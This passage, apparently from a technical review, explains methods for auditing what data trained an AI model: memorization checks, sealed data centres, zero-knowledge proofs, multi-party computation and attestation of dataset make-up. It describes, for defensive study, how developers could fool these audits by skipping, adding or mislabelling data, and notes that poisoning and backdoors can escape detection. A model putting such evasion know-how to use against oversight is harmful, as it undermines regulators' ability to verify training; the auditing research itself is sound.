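The main cheap test relies on the fact that a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues give each record d a memorization score at each checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-back records − loss on d

The held-back records come from the same dataset, but the developer does not train on them. Suppose their average loss is 3.20 at both checkpoint 6 and checkpoint 7, while the loss on a forum post falls from 3.19 to 3.05. The post's score, which is the held-back average minus the post's own loss, rises from 0.01 to 0.15. This suggests that the model trained on the post between those checkpoints, so a transcript that places it in segment 12 would look doubtful. The auditor averages over many records because a single record is weak evidence.

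To test this, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on web text for 18,000 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training into 18 segments. On average, the score for each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then declined. The pattern disappeared when they assigned the records to segments in a false order.

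Choi and colleagues found the same effect in Pythia, a family of open models whose developer, EleutherAI, has published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, and by then the scores of new and held-back records overlapped almost completely in the smallest model. The trend with size is encouraging, but all these models are very small by current standards, and they call for tests on other architectures and kinds of data.

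The same scores limit how much of a segment the developer can have skipped. The auditor finds the jump in score that only 10% of held-back records fall below. Records that the model trained on rarely fall below this line. Skipped records behave like held-back ones and do so about 10% of the time. If the developer skipped a share κ of the segment, at least 10% of that share must lie below the line, so

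κ ≤ λ = (share of the segment below the line) ÷ (share of held-back records below the line).

If 0.5% of the segment's records lie below the line, λ is 0.5 ÷ 10, so the developer skipped at most about 5% of the segment. If 5% lie below it, the limit rises to 50%. That would give the auditor a reason to repeat the segment, though it would not prove that the developer skipped half the data.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 runs that skipped 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. The test consistently distinguished honest segments from altered ones using 1% of the data, even when only a small share was skipped. It also gave tight limits for honest Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but not for the 70-million-parameter one. An auditor could use the test to check a claim that a model received a required amount of safety training.

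### Fixing the starting point and the order

A transcript could pass these tests and still be false if the developer found a second dataset that would lead to the same weights through genuine training. Choi and colleagues make such a search much harder by taking away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. Both must follow from a seed computed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

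Here d₁ to dₐ are the records, and H and ‖ mean the same as in the Merkle tree. The developer picks r, a 32-bit random number, so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. A public random-number generator turns s into the starting weights and the order of the records. The last records in that order become the held-back set. The auditor can recompute s from the hashes of the records, without seeing the records.

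If the developer later changes one letter of the lentil soup recipe, the seed s changes completely and gives the records an unrelated order. On a dataset of realistic size, the checkpoints would still carry traces of the old order. To look for these traces, the auditor samples records from a segment and counts how many have a larger jump in score than the median training record. If the order is false, about half should. The probability that 70 or more out of 100 would do so by chance is about one in 25,000.

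This defence rests on an informal argument that nobody can feasibly find a second dataset, seed and set of starting weights that lead to the same model. The argument fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same weights from any starting point. Choi and colleagues expect it to hold for ordinary neural networks, but they leave the exact conditions to later work.

Together, the tests address every attack on proof-of-learning published by then that works on large models. Choi and colleagues simulated some of these attacks and detected them. They ruled out others by argument, because those attacks depend on choices that the fixed seed removes. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the random start and order and the memorization checks powerful defences, but add that these have had limited experimental testing and that new attacks remain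 possible.

An auditor has the advantage of testing after the developer has fixed its transcript, so the auditor can run tests it has kept secret, or store the transcript and apply better tests years later.

### Extra data and the cost of finding it

Undeclared records are harder to detect than skipped ones, because the auditor cannot compute memorization scores for records it does not know about. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more text, consisting of GitHub code, to one of the 18 GPT-2 segments. The memorization test showed nothing unusual, but the weights had moved further than in neighbouring segments. When they repeated the segment with only the declared data, the result clearly differed from the reported checkpoint. On the smallest Pythia model, repeating a segment revealed an addition of about 3%.

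Repeating a training segment can expose added data only if the developer added data to that segment. If the developer added data throughout the run, the auditor can repeat almost any segment. If the developer added data to only one of 18 segments and the weight changes don't reveal which, an auditor who repeats three at random has a one-in-six chance of including it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

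According to the paper, its new tests take as little as 1.3% of the computation used for training. The auditor computes four sets of losses, each on a sample 1% the size of the training data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step. That gives 4 × 1% × ⅓, or 1.3%. Repeating segments of the training takes more computation. In a run with 18 equal segments, each repetition adds 5.6%, so an auditor who repeated three would use about 18% of the original computation in total.

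### Two admissions

Choi and colleagues are open about two limits that matter a great deal for hidden data.

In the paper's protocol, the auditor sees the training data, the weights and the code. The paper assumes that the auditor is allowed to receive this material and will keep it secret, and leaves confidentiality to future work. As it stands, the protocol therefore does not help a developer that cannot share its data.

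A false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few records will also almost certainly pass. Any audit that uses much less compute than the original training run has this weakness, because it examines only a fraction of the run. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, which may involve very few records. The 250 poisoned documents in the earlier sampling example make up 0.000025% of a dataset of one billion, far below the 3% to 50% additions to single segments that the method detected.

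The protocol is better suited to detecting large omissions, such as a whole undeclared collection of hacking manuals or a training run much longer than the developer reported. When auditing for poisoning or consent, it can support a claim that the declared dataset is broadly the one that trained the model, but it can't rule out a few undeclared records.

### Checking in a sealed data centre

To get around the first limit, Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the developer and the auditor use a neutral data centre that both trust. It would have no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so the developer's data could not leave it.

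1. The developer gives the auditor hashes of the settings, the checkpoints and the training records in order.
2. The auditor chooses which segments to repeat. To help with the choice, the developer may have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints.
3. The auditor loads the hashes into the data centre, and the developer loads the material itself. The computers there confirm that the two match.
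4. The computers repeat the chosen segments and report only whether they passed.
5. The computers run the audit function on the records and report its result.

The last step runs the agreed test on the data that the previous steps tied to the model. If the test is for a rare problem, the developer has to load the whole dataset rather than a sample.

The data centre also has to check the training code, because rerunning rigged code faithfully will reproduce the rigged result. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to follow the standard structure of gradient descent and recomputing some gradients with independent software. These checks would be imperfect too, and they need the same protection as the data.

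Such a facility would be hard to set up. The auditor must trust its computers to report correctly, and the developer must trust them not to leak. Shavit suggests a third party could run it, or both sides could oversee it jointly. It would need chips like those the developer used, perhaps with a separate cluster for each type of chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed it among the things governments and companies would have to build.

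Choi and colleagues suggest a variant that needs less hardware. The auditor asks the developer to rerun a segment of training on the developer's own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The auditor then picks one of the shorter segments and repeats the request until the segment is small enough to check on modest equipment. Another option is attested training inside secure hardware, which would not need a separate site but depends on the security of the chips.

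### Data that does not exist yet

The fixed seed requires the developer to hash every record before training starts. In reinforcement learning this is often impossible. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a grading program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the scored answers. The updated model then writes the next batch. The developer can't hash those answers in advance because they depend on weights that training hasn't produced yet.

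Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to this kind of training. It can handle data that arrives in large batches, as long as each batch is complete before training on it begins. The developer computes a new seed for each batch and uses it to set the order of the records. Each batch must contain enough records that the developer cannot try seeds until it finds a convenient order. Reinforcement learning that updates the model after every small set of answers does not meet this condition.

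An auditor could also check the computation that generated the answers. The developer would commit in advance to the problems, the grading program and the code that generates the answers. The auditor would then load a checkpoint, regenerate a sample of the answers and compare them with the ones in the transcript. Baker and colleagues propose asking developers for the program behind their synthetic data and regenerating a sample of a model's outputs. They think hardware noise can be controlled with little overhead when a model is only producing answers. They also suggest testing whether the developer generated the data in a way that would help it cheat, but they present this as a possible solution and report no experiment. Until someone shows that it works, transcripts give much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than about training on a fixed collection of text.

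### Undeclared training runs

Even a perfect transcript covers only the run that the developer declares, so an auditor has to inspect the computers to find undeclared runs. Shavit proposes that AI chips should record hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that explains each hash. Shavit estimates that for a company with 100,000 chips, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end.

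Baker and colleagues describe a different approach, called compute accounting. The auditor estimates how much computing a data centre did, for example from its power consumption, and checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. The amount is hard to estimate because a chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of its capacity, depending on the task.

Both methods are meant for very large training runs. Further training on a few thousand poisoned records takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in such a run, and Shavit says the proposed system would not cover small-scale training. A developer could therefore pass the audit, spend an afternoon training the model on undeclared data, and release the result.

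The auditor therefore has to check the released model as well. If a cloud company hosts it, Chan and colleagues suggest that the auditor give the company a hash of the audited weights and that the company refuse to run a model that doesn't match. If the developer uses its own computers, an auditor who holds the audited weights can send unusual prompts to both the audited and released models and compare the probabilities they assign to possible next words. Developers sometimes add noise to these probabilities to make their models harder to copy, so the auditor would need to know how they add it. If only the developer holds the final weights, Chan and colleagues see little an outsider can do to confirm that the public is using the model that passed.

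## Zero-knowledge proofs about training data

The developer trains the model and runs the audit function on its own machines, then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a short file that anyone can check without seeing the data. The auditor needs to trust only the mathematics and the program that checks the file, whereas a sealed data centre requires both sides to trust the operator and the chips. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, and proving a single training step on a small model can take minutes.

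### Turning a computation into equations

Proof systems work in a finite field. Its numbers are the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, where q is a very large prime, and arithmetic wraps around at q as hours do on a clock. Addition and multiplication are exact, but the field has no decimals. Model weights are decimals, so the developer multiplies each one by a scale factor, such as 2¹⁵, and rounds the result to a whole number.

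The developer then writes every intermediate value of the computation into a large grid and proves that the grid obeys rules of three kinds:

- Two cells hold the same value.
- Certain cells in a row appear together in a published table.
- The cells in a row satisfy an equation that uses only addition and multiplication.

A count of matching records is easy to express in this form. Each record gets a cell m, and the rule m(m − 1) = 0 requires m to be 0 or 1. Another rule requires the reported count to equal the sum of these cells, and further rules ensure that each m is 1 if the text of its record matches and 0 if it doesn't.

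Division takes more work because training needs rounded results, and division in a finite field does not round. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, solve this by checking a division instead of performing it. Suppose b should be a/c rounded to the nearest whole number. The developer supplies b and a remainder r, and the proof checks that

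2a + c = 2c·b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c.

If a = 17 and c = 5, then a/c is 3.4 and b should be 3. The left side is 39 and the right side is 30 + r, so r is 9, which is within the allowed range of 0 to 9. If the developer claimed b = 4, r would have to be −1, which wraps around to the very large number q − 1. If it claimed b = 2, r would be 19. A table of permitted values contains neither number, so only b = 3 passes.

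The rounding method matters because training changes weights by tiny amounts. With a scale factor of 1,000, an update of 0.0007 becomes 0.7. Rounding down turns it into 0, so the weight doesn't change, while rounding to the nearest whole number gives 1. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rounded down instead, the accuracy of one image model fell from 70.4% to 59.1%.

The softmax, which turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities, needed similar care. If the true probabilities are ⅓ and ⅔, a simple version with a scale factor of 1,000 returns 0 and 1. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues avoid this by scaling the numbers up a second time before dividing, and training failed without this change.

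### What a proof guarantees

The developer turns each column of the grid into a polynomial, a formula such as 3x² + 5x + 1, whose values at agreed points are the entries in the column. The developer commits to these polynomials, and the rules become equations between them, which the auditor checks instead of going through the grid row by row. If every row obeys the rules, the two sides of each equation are the same polynomial. If any row breaks a rule, the two sides of at least one equation are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points.

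The auditor therefore picks one random point and checks the equations there. If q is about 2²⁵⁴ and d is four million, a false grid has less than a one in 10⁶⁹ chance of passing. The developer adds random values to the polynomials beforehand, so the numbers it discloses at that point reveal nothing about the data. A hash of the commitments can replace the auditor's random choice, which lets the developer publish a single file that anyone can check later.

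Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*, define the three properties that a proof system of this kind must have:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and the developer follows the protocol, the auditor accepts the proof, except with negligible probability.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a developer with any feasible amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of getting it accepted.
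- **Zero knowledge:** the auditor learns nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, someone who has never seen the data could produce an imitation of the exchange that no feasible test can distinguish from the real one.

The developer with four records wants to prove that none contains any of the 100 maths questions word for word. If the forum post copies question 17, soundness prevents the developer from proving a count of 0. If the post only paraphrases the question, the count is 0, and completeness ensures that the developer can prove it.

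A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the training data beyond the audit's result, but the result itself can expose the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that an audit function could return the training data itself. A developer would refuse to run such an audit.

### ZkAudit step by step

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call their system ZkAudit. It first ties a model to a dataset and then answers questions about the dataset.

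1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training record, with the commitments sorted by value.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the records.
3. The developer trains from random weights or from a public model. For each batch, it proves that it correctly computed the model's predictions, the gradient and the new weights.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
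5. The auditor sends an audit function, which may use both the data and the weights.
6. The developer runs the function and publishes the result with a proof. The proof includes a hash of the weights, so the developer cannot switch to another model.

A developer who controls the order of the training data can use it to make the model behave differently on chosen inputs, even if none of the records are bad. Randomizing the order prevents this attack.

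ZkAudit requires a proof of every training step, so it can catch the few undeclared records that the spot checks of Choi and colleagues can miss. If a developer trained on an extra, undeclared record, the new weights would not satisfy the equations for that step, and the developer could not produce a valid proof. But if training starts from a public model, the proof does not cover the data used to train that model.

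Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoning. If the committed dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, the developer can still correctly prove that the model was trained on that dataset. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, but not its weights.

The auditor needs separate evidence about anything the developer did to the data before committing to it. For example, if the developer cropped a photographer's pictures first, the audit function runs only on the cropped versions. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest adding proofs that other researchers have developed for database queries and data preparation.

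A long training run is slightly less secure than a single proof, because forging any one step is enough to cheat. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a run with millions of steps loses about 25 bits of security. Their proof system starts with 128 bits, so about 100 remain, and forging a proof would still take an infeasible amount of computation.

The tested version also relies on public parameters derived from a secret random number, and anyone who knew that number could forge proofs. More than 75 parties generated the parameters together, and the secret is safe if at least one of them was honest. An alternative version needs no such secret but produces larger proofs.

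### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes little compute. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters. The proof for one training step on one image was 9 kB and took about 10 milliseconds to check.

Producing that proof took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of 2¹² and 328.3 seconds with 2¹⁵. Each doubling of the scale factor roughly doubled the time because it doubles the size of the lookup tables. But the higher precision kept accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training on all three image datasets tested. On photographs of flowers, for example, the model scored 79.7%, compared with 80.4% under ordinary training.

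Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of proving whole training runs without producing the full proofs. They ran the training and based their estimates on the time per step and the price of a rented Amazon server, $1.286 an hour. The cheapest run that stayed within 1% of ordinary accuracy would have cost $282 to prove.

In one copyright audit, a neural network computes a list of numbers describing each training image, and the developer proves that none of these lists is too similar to the one for the copyright holder's picture. For 1,020 flower photographs, the audit cost an extra $108, or about 10.6 cents per image.

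If the cost grew in proportion to the number of images, the same audit of a billion images would cost

$108 ÷ 1,020 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ $106 million.

This cost estimate is simple arithmetic, and nobody has run an audit of that size. At the same hourly price, that amount would pay for 10,000 servers for about 11 months. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect that folding, which merges many similar computations into one proof, would cut costs by a factor of ten or more, but they had not implemented it. Auditing a random sample of 10,000 images would cost only about $1,060, but a sample that small usually misses rare problems.

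Auditing text could take much less computation than auditing images, or much more, depending on the check. The proof for the image audit has to include running a neural network on every picture. A search for shared 13-grams needs only hashing and comparison, which should take far less computation per document. A classifier like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would take more than the image audit, because ModernBERT-Large has over 100 times as many parameters as MobileNet v2 and has to score every chunk of a long document. Proving the training is also harder for text, because language models are far larger than these image classifiers.

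### Cheaper proofs and narrower claims

Proving the whole training process takes work proportional to the number of training steps, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out. Later systems try to make each step take less computation or avoid proving the steps altogether. An auditor needs to know which approach a system takes, because one that doesn't prove the training steps may prove little about the data.

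Like ZkAudit, Kaizen (Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent on committed data produced a model. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that Kaizen takes 882 seconds per training step for VGG-11, an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that Kaizen does not include the softmax, so it cannot prove that a classifier was trained in the usual way.

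Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can take less computation to prove. A common method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices called adapters. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, ordinary training adjusts 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 (the rank sets the adapter's size) has only 65,536. The developer still has to prove the computation that passes through the fixed weights, but has far fewer updates to prove.

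*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves every LoRA update on a committed dataset and combines the proofs for the whole run into one file of about 4 MB. Each record has tags for its source, licence and subject, and the developer can prove that training stayed within limits based on these tags. One test capped medical records at 5% of each pass through the data. But the proof doesn't check whether the tags are accurate, so a developer could evade the cap by labelling medical records as general ones.

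VeriLoRA also produces proofs of LoRA fine-tuning, and Liao and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Both systems start from an existing base model and prove nothing about the data used to train it. The illustrator could use their proofs to check whether a company used a drawing in fine-tuning, but not whether the base model had already been trained on it.

Shang and Chen (2026) instead prove limits on how far a fine-tuned model departs from its base. A developer can show, for instance, that only a small number of weights changed. An auditor could use this to rule out extensive undeclared fine-tuning, but the proof does not show which data caused the change.

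Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, aim to prove that a language model's answer comes from a model trained on an approved dataset. In their example, a hospital signs a description of its dataset, which includes a commitment to the records. A company fine-tunes a model on the data and sends each answer with a proof of four facts:

- The hospital signed the description of the dataset.
- The company correctly computed the difference between the old and new weights.
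- It correctly computed a short fingerprint of that difference, using random numbers derived from secrets tied to the signed description.
- A hash links the proof to the question, the answer and the dataset description.

None of these facts involves a training step. A company could obtain the hospital's signature, train on entirely different records, then compute the weight difference and fingerprint honestly, and every check would pass. Namazi and colleagues prove a soundness theorem, but its definition of forgery covers only proofs that use a description the hospital never signed. ZKPROV therefore shows that the company has an approved dataset and a changed model, but not that training on the dataset changed the model. Namazi and colleagues suggest adding a proof of training such as Kaizen, which would establish that connection but bring back the computation that ZKPROV avoids.

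zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids claims about the training data. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average loss, and the range of values that counts as a pass. The developer commits to the weights. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, and the developer runs the model on them and proves the resulting score. Because the developer cannot adjust the model to the test, this avoids a weakness of certificates based on the developer's own data, which can fail on fresh data.

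For benchmark contamination, a zero-knowledge proof of the model's score on a new test may be more useful than a count of copied questions. An auditor can write 100 new maths problems, which the model cannot have memorised, and get a proof of its score on them. But this does not show whether the old test was in the training data, and an illustrator cannot use it to check whether a drawing was.

| System | What the developer proves | Model tested | Time to produce the proof |
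|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Each training step on committed data | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters | 47.5 to 328.3 s per image |
| Kaizen | Each training step on committed data | VGG-11, 10.1 million parameters | 882 s per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Each LoRA update on committed data | LoRA adapters of rank 8 and 16 | 16.8 s and 31.2 s per step |
| ZKPROV | A signature on the dataset's description and a change in weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.84 to 1.45 s, or 122 s |
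| zkLLMPoT | The model's score on the auditor's test | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters | 41 to 59 s and 131 s |

The last two systems handle much larger models partly because they prove much less. Several of the reported times should also be treated with caution. Namazi and colleagues report 0.84 to 1.45 seconds in their main results, depending on the number of layers, but 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems. Liang and colleagues timed the parts of their proof separately on synthetic numbers and added the times together, so their figures do not come from complete proofs of a real model's score.

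The proving times in Verifiable Fine-Tuning are hard to reconcile with the others. It reports 16.8 seconds to prove a training step, with batches of 64 examples of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). zkLLMPoT needs 15.7 seconds to prove a single forward pass over 512 tokens, with no gradients or updates, even for its smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. Verifiable Fine-Tuning used up to four graphics processors and zkLLMPoT used one, but that does not explain so large a gap. A still smaller base model might explain it, but the results give only the rank of the adapters and the length of the texts, not the size of the base model.

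### Finding another owner's records

ZkAudit's copyright audit compares the training data with a work whose owner is willing to show it, but some owners cannot show their data. Sharma's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, describes a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank might break European data protection law by giving the records to an auditor as evidence.

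Sharma's protocol measures the overlap between the two datasets while keeping both hidden from the auditor.

1. Before training, the bank publishes a timestamped commitment to its records. It uses a structure called a zero-knowledge set, which makes it possible to prove that an item is in the set, or that it is not, without revealing the other items.
2. The company commits to its training data in two ways. One set of commitments covers the columns of the table, such as all the credit limits, and the other covers the rows, with one commitment per customer.
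3. The company uses the column commitments to prove each training step.
4. Each row commitment serves as a lookup key. For every training record, the auditor checks a proof that its key is in the bank's set or that it is not.

The auditor learns how many training records match the bank's data, but not what any record contains.

Sharma tested the protocol on a public dataset of credit card customers, with up to 23 values per customer. It identified every record from the bank's set and flagged no others. Proving a training step took up to about 3 seconds, and each membership check added 20 kB and 4.5 milliseconds. For a billion records, the checks alone would add 20 terabytes and, if run one after another, 52 days. The protocol supports only linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than neural networks.

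The protocol also does not prove that the column commitments and the row commitments contain the same data. A dishonest company could put the stolen records in the columns, train on them, and put harmless records in the rows. The training proof and the membership checks would both pass, but for different datasets. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

Sharma found that the protocol's verifier for linear regression did not check whether the prediction errors used in training were consistent with the labels in the data. The thesis adds the missing equation. Because a proof guarantees only what its equations cover, an auditor who relies on one also needs experts to review those equations.

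The protocol misses near-copies because its lookup matches only identical records. If the company rounds each customer's income to the nearest €100, every record whose income changes gets a new key, and the proof correctly shows that the new key is not in the bank's set. Developers often rescale numbers before training, which can have the same effect. To prevent such mismatches, the bank and the company would have to agree on a standard format, but a company that wanted to hide its use of the data could still change one digit in each record.

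A similarity test like ZkAudit's can catch altered copies, but it takes far more computing time. At the prices Waiwitlikhit and colleagues paid, it took about five minutes of server time per image, compared with 4.5 milliseconds for Sharma's exact lookup. It also requires a similarity threshold, and two bank customers with similar incomes and debts may look like copies of each other.

Even an exact match does not prove theft, because the bank in Sharma's example had licensed customer data to the company before the breach. To distinguish stolen records from licensed ones, the bank would have to leave the licensed records out of its commitment or commit to them separately.

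## Multi-party computation and tests of a dataset's make-up

ZkAudit and similar systems assume that one developer holds all the training data, but sometimes the data is divided among several parties. For example, several hospitals may want to train a model on all their patients' records when the law forbids them to show those records to one another. Multi-party computation (MPC) lets them compute a result from their combined data without any of them seeing the others' records. A single developer can also use MPC by splitting its data between servers run by different organisations.

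### Splitting a count between two servers

Suppose hospital A has 7 records of a rare disease and hospital B has 5. An auditor wants the total, but neither hospital will disclose its own count. They use two servers and arithmetic that wraps around at 1,000.

To split its number, 7, Hospital A picks a random number, 412, and sends it to server 1. It sends 595 to server 2, because 412 + 595 = 1,007, which wraps around to 7 when totals restart from 0 at 1,000. Hospital B splits its 5 in the same way. Each server adds the two numbers it has received and sends the result to the auditor.

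| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum after wrapping around |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital A | 412 | 595 | 7 |
| Hospital B | 830 | 175 | 5 |
| Total | 242 | 770 | 12 |

The numbers the servers hold are called shares, and the method is called secret sharing. Server 1 learns nothing about hospital A's count from 412, because the hospital could have sent that number whatever its count was. The auditor learns only the total, 12.

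The servers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Counting in MPC therefore requires little communication. Training a neural network requires a lot, because it involves an enormous number of multiplications.

### Servers that cheat or collude

This example assumes both servers are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn what they can from the numbers they receive. A malicious server could subtract 3 from its total. The auditor would then get 9 and see nothing wrong.

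Protocols that withstand malicious servers add redundant information to the shares. One common method attaches a tag that depends on a secret key, which the servers also hold only as shares. A server that alters a number cannot compute the matching tag, so the others notice and stop. This protection takes a lot of computation. In *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), which describes an auditing system for models trained in MPC, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues trained a small image model with three servers. Training took 15.2 hours with semi-honest servers, and they estimate it would take 5.3 days with protection against malicious ones.

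If the two servers in the example collude, they can add their shares and read both hospitals' counts, and neither hospital would find out. Tags don't help, since the servers haven't altered anything. Some protocols divide the data among all the parties and keep it secret even if all but one collude. Faster protocols need an honest majority, so with three servers the data is safe as long as no two of them collude.

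No version checks whether the inputs are true. If hospital A enters 0 instead of 7, the servers will correctly compute a total of 5.

### Testing data before joint training

A bank that trains a model with other banks takes a risk by relying on data it can't inspect. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for the parties to test one another's data before training.

1. Each party loads its data twice, as shares for the MPC and as commitments for a zero-knowledge proof system.
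2. The parties reveal which tests they want. Nobody can now adjust their data to pass, and a party that disconnects and asks to start again has to use the data it first loaded.
3. The parties check that the shares and the commitments contain the same data.
4. Each party proves statistics about its own data, such as the mean and the variance, to every other party in turn.
5. If a test concerns several parties' data, a short MPC combines the proved statistics and returns a pass or a fail.

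In step 3, the parties jointly draw a random number β and use the shares to compute

ρ = r + x₁β + x₂β² + x₃β³ + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the values in the dataset and r is a random number that masks them. The party that owns the data then proves that its commitments give the same ρ. As in a zero-knowledge proof, a random point exposes almost any difference, so a party that loaded one dataset for the tests and another for the training would almost certainly fail. Sharma's protocol lacks a check of this kind.

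HOLMES is fast because of how steps 4 and 5 divide the work. Each test of a single dataset involves two parties at a time, and the time grows in proportion to the total number of parties. In an ordinary MPC, all the parties work on every calculation, and the time grows with the square of that number.

Chang and colleagues tried HOLMES on a public dataset of telemarketing calls, giving each simulated bank 41,188 records with 21 attributes. For two banks, all the tests together took 29 seconds. With two to ten banks, it was 77 to 264 times faster than doing everything in MPC.

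Each test reveals whether the data passed, so a party could learn a value in another party's data by running many tests. For example, it could test whether a drug's average effect in that data is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until a test passes. Chang and colleagues suggest a fixed list of permitted tests or a limit on the number of tests.

### Testing several attributes at once

The banks may want to know whether their customers match the population in age, job, marital status and education taken together. Pearson's χ² test sorts the records into buckets, one for each combination of values, and adds up the differences between the actual and expected counts:

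χ² = Σ (count − expected)² ÷ expected

A large total means that the data does not fit the expected distribution.

The four attributes give 37,500 buckets. On visible data, a computer adds 1 to the right bucket for each record. Doing the same on hidden data would reveal which bucket the record belongs to, so the computer has to update all 37,500 for each record, adding 1 to the right one and 0 to the rest. This method took about 10⁵ seconds, or 28 hours.

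HOLMES avoids keeping a separate count for each bucket by using a sketch, a compressed summary that keeps enough information for the test. It also drops the division by the expected count, which leaves the sum of the squared differences. To estimate this sum, the parties assign each bucket a random sign, +1 or −1, and keep one running total. Each record adds the sign of its bucket to the total. At the end, the parties subtract the total expected under the target distribution and square the result.

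To see why this works, suppose the counts in three buckets differ from the expected counts by +3, −1 and −2. The sum of the squared differences is then 9 + 1 + 4 = 14.

| Signs | Signed sum | Squared |
|---|---:|---:|
| + + + | 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| + + − | 3 − 1 + 2 = 4 | 16 |
| + − + | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 | 4 |
| + − − | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 36 |

The squares average 56 ÷ 4 = 14, the correct value. The other four patterns reverse every sign and give the same squares. With many buckets, there are too many patterns to try them all, but the average over a random selection comes close. HOLMES uses 200 patterns, which in practice gave estimates within a factor of about 1.1 of the correct value. The parties draw the patterns only after everyone has loaded their data, so nobody can choose records whose signs cancel out.

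Each record now needs 200 updates however many buckets there are. For two parties with 100,000 records each, the sketch took 57.3 seconds with 10 buckets and 58.5 seconds with 6.25 million. On the telemarketing data, the test of four attributes took 22 seconds instead of 28 hours. Chang and colleagues report speedups of more than 10 times for tests of one attribute and up to 10,000 times for tests of several, though they had to extrapolate the slow method's times for the larger cases.

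### Reading proportions from the model's weights

HOLMES ties the tested data to the model only if the parties also train the model in MPC. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where a developer has already trained a model and must show, for example, that half the people in its training data were women. The auditor receives the model's weights but not the data.

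Their first method uses the model's weights to test the proportion. The auditor needs its own data from the same population. It draws many datasets from this data, with different shares of women, and trains a small model on each. It then trains a classifier to recognise, from the weights in a model's first layer, whether the training data had the required share. For most targets, a share within one step (10 percentage points in the table below) counts as a match.

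The auditor can set the classifier's threshold to limit either kind of error to 5%. The table shows how often the other kind then occurs.

| Required share | Honest developers rejected (false accepts at 5%) | Dishonest developers accepted (false rejects at 5%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% women, census data | 0% | 0% |
| 50% women, census data | 87% | 77% |
| 70% white people, census data | 95% | 64% |
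| 20% women, hand X-rays | 4% | 4% |
| 50% women, hand X-rays | 47% | 35% |

The method works well for extreme targets but badly for those near the middle, where a rule requiring balanced data would set its target. For the 70% target, the classifier accepted 5% of honest developers and 5% of dishonest ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

A developer can also tamper with the evidence by making small changes to the first layer and retraining the other layers to restore accuracy. On models trained on a graph of citations between papers, this fooled the classifier every time. When Duddu and colleagues added altered models to the classifier's training, it detected all the altered citation models. The improved method, which they call robust, still accepted up to 35% of altered census models.

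The fallback is multi-party computation (MPC), in which the developer splits its training data and the model's starting weights into shares and sends them to two servers run by different companies. The servers check the proportion, train the model on the same shares, and send both results to the auditor. Because both steps use the same data, the developer cannot show the servers a balanced dataset and train this model on another. The auditor then compares this model's answers with those of the model the developer supplied. Duddu and colleagues assume that the answers will match perfectly, but rounding differences between training runs may prevent this.

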